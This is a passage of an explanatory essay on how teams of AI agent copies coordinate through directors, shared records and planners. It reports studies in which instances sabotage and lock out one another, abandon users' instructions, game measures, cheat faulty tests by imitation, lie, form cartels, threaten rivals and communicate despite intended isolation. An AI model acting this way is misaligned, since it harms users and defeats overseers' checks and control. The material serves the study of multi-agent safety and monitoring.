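| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

Teams still helped, but neither architecture was consistently better. The formula Kim and colleagues had fitted to their earlier results predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, but the hybrid wasn't best for any of them. In the original data, the formula had correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it. Someone choosing an architecture for a new model should therefore test the candidates on that model rather than rely on the formula.

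A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. On BrowseComp, a related test of web search, Anthropic reported 83.7% for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 86.6% for a multi-agent version.

Three works from 2026 extend leaderless teams far beyond three agents. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) found no loss of quality as self-organizing teams grew from 4 agents to 256, but weaker models did better with a fixed structure. That exception fits Anthropic's finding that the model matters more than the instructions. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents with nobody assigning jobs. It attributes the diminishing returns in earlier work, including Kim and colleagues', to letting agents read unlimited messages. *Agensh* (2026) goes up to 1,024 agents and argues that an orchestrator's own capacity limits how many workers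 it can manage, as the bank's director found with its queue. Orchestrators can still work at this size, though, since the thousand-agent team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a lead.

Fixed budgets are a separate limitation, because a company with spare computers may care more about finishing quickly than about saving tokens. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mid-sized model they had trained to work in teams. One copy acted as CEO and could hire up to eight others as specialists, choose their roles and dismiss them. All the copies had the same weights, and training rewarded them for the team's result.

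The full team scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher than a single agent across 16 benchmarks. Most of that gain came from using more tokens. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team, it achieved about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long. Eight agents working separately, with another copy choosing the best answer, scored about as well as the team but took nearly twice as long, so the team's main benefit here was speed.

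Even so, the eight specialists didn't help with coding, where the score on one command-line benchmark fell from 48% to 42%. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, four specialists did better than eight. Two models without this training mostly did worse as teams than as single agents in the same software, although this may be because they were unfamiliar with its tools. Being copies of one model was evidently not enough for them to work well together.

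Training also changed how the teams organized themselves. At first, nearly all specialists in software projects reported directly to the CEO. Later, CEOs more often hired a lead engineer, who wrote the main version of the program while others tested and added to it. Specialists read the lead's log 15 times as often as another specialist's, and the CEO relied on it to follow the whole project. Yet the lead spent only 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists. The rest of the team kept their work consistent with the code the lead had written.

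## Coordinating through a shared record

The specialists in Zarov and colleagues' teams coordinated largely by reading the lead engineer's code and log. A team can also work this way without a lead. Each instance reads a shared record of tasks, results and notes, chooses something to do, and writes down the result for others to build on. The instances don't have to wait for orders or message one another.

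As Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), ants and termites coordinate without communicating directly, because each insect changes its surroundings and the changes affect what the next one does. Biologists call this stigmergy. A termite that finds a half-built wall can add to it without meeting the termites that started it.

Computer scientists had a similar idea decades ago. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* cites a 1962 paper by Allen Newell and a 1986 survey of "blackboard" systems by H. Penny Nii. In a blackboard system, several specialized programs read a shared store of partial solutions and add to it when they can. In speech recognition, for example, one program might post guesses about words and another might combine them into phrases.

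With a shared record, each instance needs one connection instead of a link to every other instance, but it still has to read what the others write. Mao and Mirhoseini (2026) limit this reading in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* by showing an agent the whole record once and afterward only active work, new entries and changes of status. They tell each agent to reserve part of the task and publish other parts for its peer, without waiting for a complete plan.

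### The first Fermat proof

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days using Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work and forgot which results depended on which.

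The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorems. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how agents split up a proof there:

1. An agent posts the statement of a theorem, which nobody can edit afterward.
2. An agent proves it from several smaller statements, even if nobody has proved those yet. The platform checks that the smaller statements together imply the larger one.
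3. Each smaller statement becomes a task that any agent can prove, disprove or split further.
4. Once all the pieces have proofs, the platform marks the larger theorem as proved.

An agent working on one piece needs to know only what that piece states, and other agents can use the result regardless of how it was proved. Fixed statements therefore remove much of the dependence between tasks. In many other large Lean projects, people or an orchestrator must review and merge each change. Chen and colleagues consider this too much work for a platform open to everyone.

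Someone still has to choose good statements. If two agents state the same result in incompatible ways, others can't combine the work that builds on each version, and a false statement undermines everything that depends on it. On Prove2Me, a person normally approves the goal, the definitions and the main intermediate results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line goal. The agents wrote the other statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them.

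These checks caught mistakes even though the reviewers were copies of the authors. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement after arguing that a particular case would work. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement.

The researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally asked the agents to prioritize certain work, such as finishing Mazur's theorem, one of the main steps. Otherwise the agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. They also coordinated by objecting to one another's claims and handing over tasks.

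The graph was a good guide to what the agents had proved, but the time estimates in their shared plan were unreliable. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan's estimate for the remaining work on Mazur's theorem was one to three weeks, but the agents finished it that evening.

The agents also repeated one another's work where the graph didn't cover it. Each proof file contained small supporting results that had no entry in the graph. About two in five theorem statements in these files matched a statement in another file word for word, and one basic result appeared in more than 300 files.

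### A thousand agents and one lead

Anthropic then tried to reproduce the proof with general-purpose tools and no researcher directing the work. The table compares the two projects, using figures from Anthropic and Martin.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Team | Dozens of agents and a researcher | One lead agent and 999 helpers |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph of theorems | A database and a code repository |
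| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team had a large head start. It received 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the first team had already proved. It also ran a newer model. The comparison therefore can't show that a thousand agents under a lead work better than dozens with Prove2Me. It shows that an ordinary database can be enough to coordinate agents when someone has already divided the problem into major steps.

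A database can process an agent's claim on a task as a transaction, so if two agents try to take the same task at the same moment, only one succeeds. This prevents the collisions that identical copies are prone to. A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the main repository.

The lead had formal authority to assign the work, but it can't have directed the helpers closely. If it had spent one minute on each assignment and done nothing else, it could have made about 1,700 assignments in 28.7 hours, or fewer than two per helper. It could have assigned tasks in large batches, but then the helpers would have had to work out the details. Helpers also used the database to claim tasks, which suggests that they chose some of their own work. The lead probably acted more like an officer giving a mission order than like the bank's director, which answers every question.

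### Searching for software flaws

The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws also used a forum as their shared record. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Overall, the group found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the agents with fixed search areas, but the two methods had similar yields in the core code that both searched.

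The forum therefore didn't make the agents noticeably more efficient at searching the same code. It may have helped them decide where else to look, and they did build their own tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw. To separate the forum's effect from the effect of being free to search anywhere, Anthropic would need a third group with the same freedom but no forum.

The small overlap between the two methods' results suggests that many more flaws remained. The forum group found 12 of the other group's 21 flaws, or 57%. About half of the 266 flaws it found, or 133, were in the core code. If those 133 were also 57% of the total there, the core code contained about 230 flaws. The real number is probably higher, because copies of a model tend to notice the same things, so their results overlap more than they would by chance. The forum recorded only what agents had found, so they could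 not use it to learn which flaws everyone had missed.

### From a shared file to planners

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, first coordinated its agents through a shared record but later gave it up. The agents, which were building a web browser from scratch, had equal roles and used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. To prevent conflicting claims, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that twenty agents accomplished only as much as two or three.

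A lock makes agents queue, much as a director does. If each agent holds the lock for 40% of the time it spends on a task, a team of any size can do no more work than two and a half agents that never have to wait. The Fermat team's database avoided this because it could record a claim almost instantly, and agents didn't have to remember to unlock anything.

Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole.

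Cursor then put one agent in charge, which caused new problems. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this agent eventually had to plan, assign tasks, review code and merge changes. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was finished when it wasn't. The company replaced it with a tree of planners, each of which could hand part of its job to a subplanner. Workers completed single tasks and reported back to the planner that had requested them. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

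By July 2026, Cursor had added new shared records to this hierarchy. Agents now write their design decisions in shared documents, and they maintain a short guide that every agent receives when it starts. An agent that changes important code outside its own task also leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt. This is close to stigmergy, since the first agent doesn't have to know which other agents its change will affect.

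The bank could do the same by giving amounts in cents a different data type from amounts in euros. The invoice program would no longer compile after the switch, so the instance repairing it would learn about the change before any customer got a wrong bill.

Lin compared Cursor's old and new systems on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5 as the model, agents in the old system caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor stopped the agents in the second hour. They had also written three separate packages for handling database queries. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents didn't know about, and later passed all of it. But Cursor had changed many things at once, including the software that stores and merges code, so the result doesn't show how much the shared records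 helped.

Cursor's agents probably needed planners more than the Fermat agents did because nobody had given them a precise list of parts to build. An agent that proves a difficult result has clearly made progress, even if it knows little about the rest of the proof. Someone building a browser must decide what the parts are and how they fit together. Cursor's early experiments also used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were much weaker than the models behind either Fermat proof.

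### What the record centralizes

A shared record, like the bank's list of faults, centralizes information about the state of the work but can let each instance choose its own task and method. The record doesn't get overloaded the way a director does, because storing an entry takes far less work than making a decision, and each instance can search for the entries it needs.

A wrong entry in a shared record can mislead every instance that relies on it. Mathematics has an unusually good defense against this, because the platform doesn't mark a theorem as proved until Lean accepts the proof. Suppose the agents had instead judged their own proofs, and each judgment had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The first Fermat proof used 29,511 theorems, so the chance that all of them were right would have been less than one in a trillion.

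Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the intended claim. On Prove2Me, an agent that sees the Lean code but not the original source translates the statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares that translation with the source.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean could make it accept an invalid proof. Because every agent relies on the same checker, such a bug could lead them all to the same error. Anthropic also ran its proof through nanoda, a checker that other programmers had written independently, and nanoda accepted it.

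Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The bank's shared list could show both the switch to cents and the invoice repair as finished because each had passed its own tests, even though the two don't fit together. The agents in Anthropic's game-building test also had a forum and a shared repository, but no program could check whether the game was good, and every swarm made a bad one.

The SQLite project falls somewhere in between, because the agents didn't have the official tests but did have the manual, which specified in detail what the program should do. Cursor also tried several kinds of reviewer. Some read a worker's full history, others saw only its output or the finished code, and some ran different models. Lin found that no single kind caught everything, but that reviewers with different views caught more together. The bank could use a similar mix of reviewers, and have each instance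 list the tests it ran and the assumptions it made, such as which currency unit a function returns, before marking a repair as finished.

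## How instances acting on their own drift from the common purpose

A shared record works best when everyone who writes in it is trying to do the same job. An instance's weights only partly determine what it tries to achieve, so the first premise of the argument about copies, that they want the same thing, isn't safe to assume. An instance's instructions, its experiences during the run and what it sees other instances doing also matter, and experiments from 2026 show that any of these can lead copies to pursue different goals.

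### Different instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which three instances of one model had instructions to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Some episodes ended by force, with one instance locking the others out, some ended when all but one refused to continue, and some ended in a truce that all three accepted. Mythos 5 instances reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

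Many truces began when instances realized that the others had conflicting orders rather than bad intentions. They apologized, undid the damage and asked a person to decide. But a truce doesn't always serve the people who gave the orders. In several episodes, Mythos 5 instances agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losing instances then abandoned their own users' instructions. One instance looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor its language.

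Most conflicts between users are milder. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users whose requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. It compared one agent serving all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could send messages. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one. The other figures are shares of the best achievable value.

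| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranked jobs by value, except in the largest teams |
| A deadline for software changes | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority, which raised the score to about 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the score to 95% |

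The separate agents often did badly because nobody took charge of the shared problem. In the computing test, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Clear priorities fixed much of this. For the software deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead as with one. The priorities worked somewhat like a commander's intent, since each agent could see how its own request fitted into the whole.

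In the fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. A single agent honored it about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the team agent that completed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed. The teams succeeded 46% of the time when they just tried again, 47% when only a lead could complete the order, and 73% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

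### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A director can also create drift by how it divides the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the team wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals.

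The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the program a single agent wrote. In a test with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing 16 or 17 more. The agents had the same weights and overall goal, and a manager directed them.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some argued that the misses were acceptable or that another agent should deal with them. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap across the five models.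 On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, these differences accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could have been due to chance.

Two remedies worked best together. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and the manager also named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The combination brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent and nearly closed the gap on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test more.

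Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either, perhaps because each could still expect the other seven to check. The bank could make one instance responsible for checking that customers get correct bills, and let it edit any module that causes a wrong bill.

### Imitating neighbors

Instances with the same instructions can still drift by copying each other. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. For example, an instance at the bank might write a program that returns the one amount a test expects and gets every other bill wrong. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, giving each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The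 instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' code, which an automated system marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

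Besides the file, team agents read a sentence explaining that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. When Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the file, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. The agents seem to have judged what people wanted partly from what the system accepted, even when their instructions clearly prohibited cheating.

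Rejecting a cheat didn't always keep agents that saw it from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Correct code couldn't pass the faulty test, so agents could learn how to pass it even from a rejected cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any label showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One agent in each network was designed to cheat. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbors' influence, since agents facing similar temptations could cheat for the same reasons. The tests that changed only the file are better evidence of imitation.

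Honest agents could slow the spread by warning the others. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after the same number of rounds. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyzed when cheating grows as agents learn from earlier solutions. Suppose each agent reads k solutions that passed the tests. It solves its own problem honestly with probability u, and cheats with probability θ if one of the k is a cheat. While cheats are rare, their share of passing solutions changes by a factor of about

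kθ/u

at each step. If k is 5 and θ is 10%, a task that agents solve 80% of the time gives a factor of about 0.6, so cheating dies out. A task they solve 25% of the time gives a factor of 2, so it doubles. The difference arises because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, cheating likewise persisted on hard tasks after the original cheater had left, and in some chains it grew.

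### Different experience

An instance can also carry a habit from one job to the next. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty file, so they had nobody to copy. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty.

The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the comparison group. This gives some support to Shulman's idea of replacing copies often to prevent drift. Bad examples also don't always leave a lasting habit. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

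Experience can also separate instances without teaching them anything bad, as in the groups that failed to pool their facts.

### What a director would cure and what it would spread

A director helps most when instructions conflict. If one instance had received all three orders to rewrite the Python program, it could have noticed the conflict before any work began and asked which language to use. At the bank, this would work only if every department sent its instructions through the director. The director would also have to make someone responsible for the whole result, or its own division of the work could recreate the problem that Srinivasan and colleagues found.

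A director can guard against bad habits that workers learn from experience by replacing the workers between jobs. The director's own habits are a bigger risk. It probably runs longer than most workers and sees more of their results, so it has more chances to learn that a shortcut is acceptable, and it can then pass the shortcut on in its orders.

A director could most easily spread drift to everyone through imitation. Suppose the bank's director accepts one cheat and shows it to all thousand instances as an example. If they behaved like Vaid's agents, the number cheating would rise from about 70 to about 940. The cheat would take time to spread in a network where each instance sees only six others. Hu and colleagues also found that an orchestrator can come to favor cheating agents when it assigns work, even if it doesn't cheat itself. Cheats pass tests, so an orchestrator that judges workers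 by their scores may mistake cheating for skill.

The director could instead stop a cheat if it recognized the cheat in time. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and letting honest agents warn the team before the work is accepted. Reversing a bad acceptance helps less. When the file included a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. A director with the same weights as the workers may also find the same excuses convincing. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues for using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family.

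### Whether better training would remove the drift

These failures may be faults of present training rather than a permanent weakness of copies. Newer models often do better. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce where Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly didn't. When Hu and colleagues showed models five solutions from an agent that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its own submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 15.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Large teams can also keep to one purpose. The thousand agents that Martin describes did so, although they had a program to check every proof.

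Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training the models to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared.

But more capable models don't automatically do better. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, had the largest gap between a team and a single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 percentage points, on the news task. Mythos models also often locked out the other instances before making peace, since a more capable agent can use force sooner. Anthropic concludes that there is no sign that these failures are permanent or that they will fix themselves.

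The evidence suggests that training can reduce drift, but this is different from assuming that copies want the same thing because they are copies. If training leaves a tendency to imitate whatever the system accepts, every copy will have it.

Training agents to work together can also have side effects. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and organized themselves without an authorized leader. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks one cause was training agents to work under an orchestrator, which made them more willing to defer to other agents. The bank needs instances that take orders from its director but not from any other instance that starts giving them.
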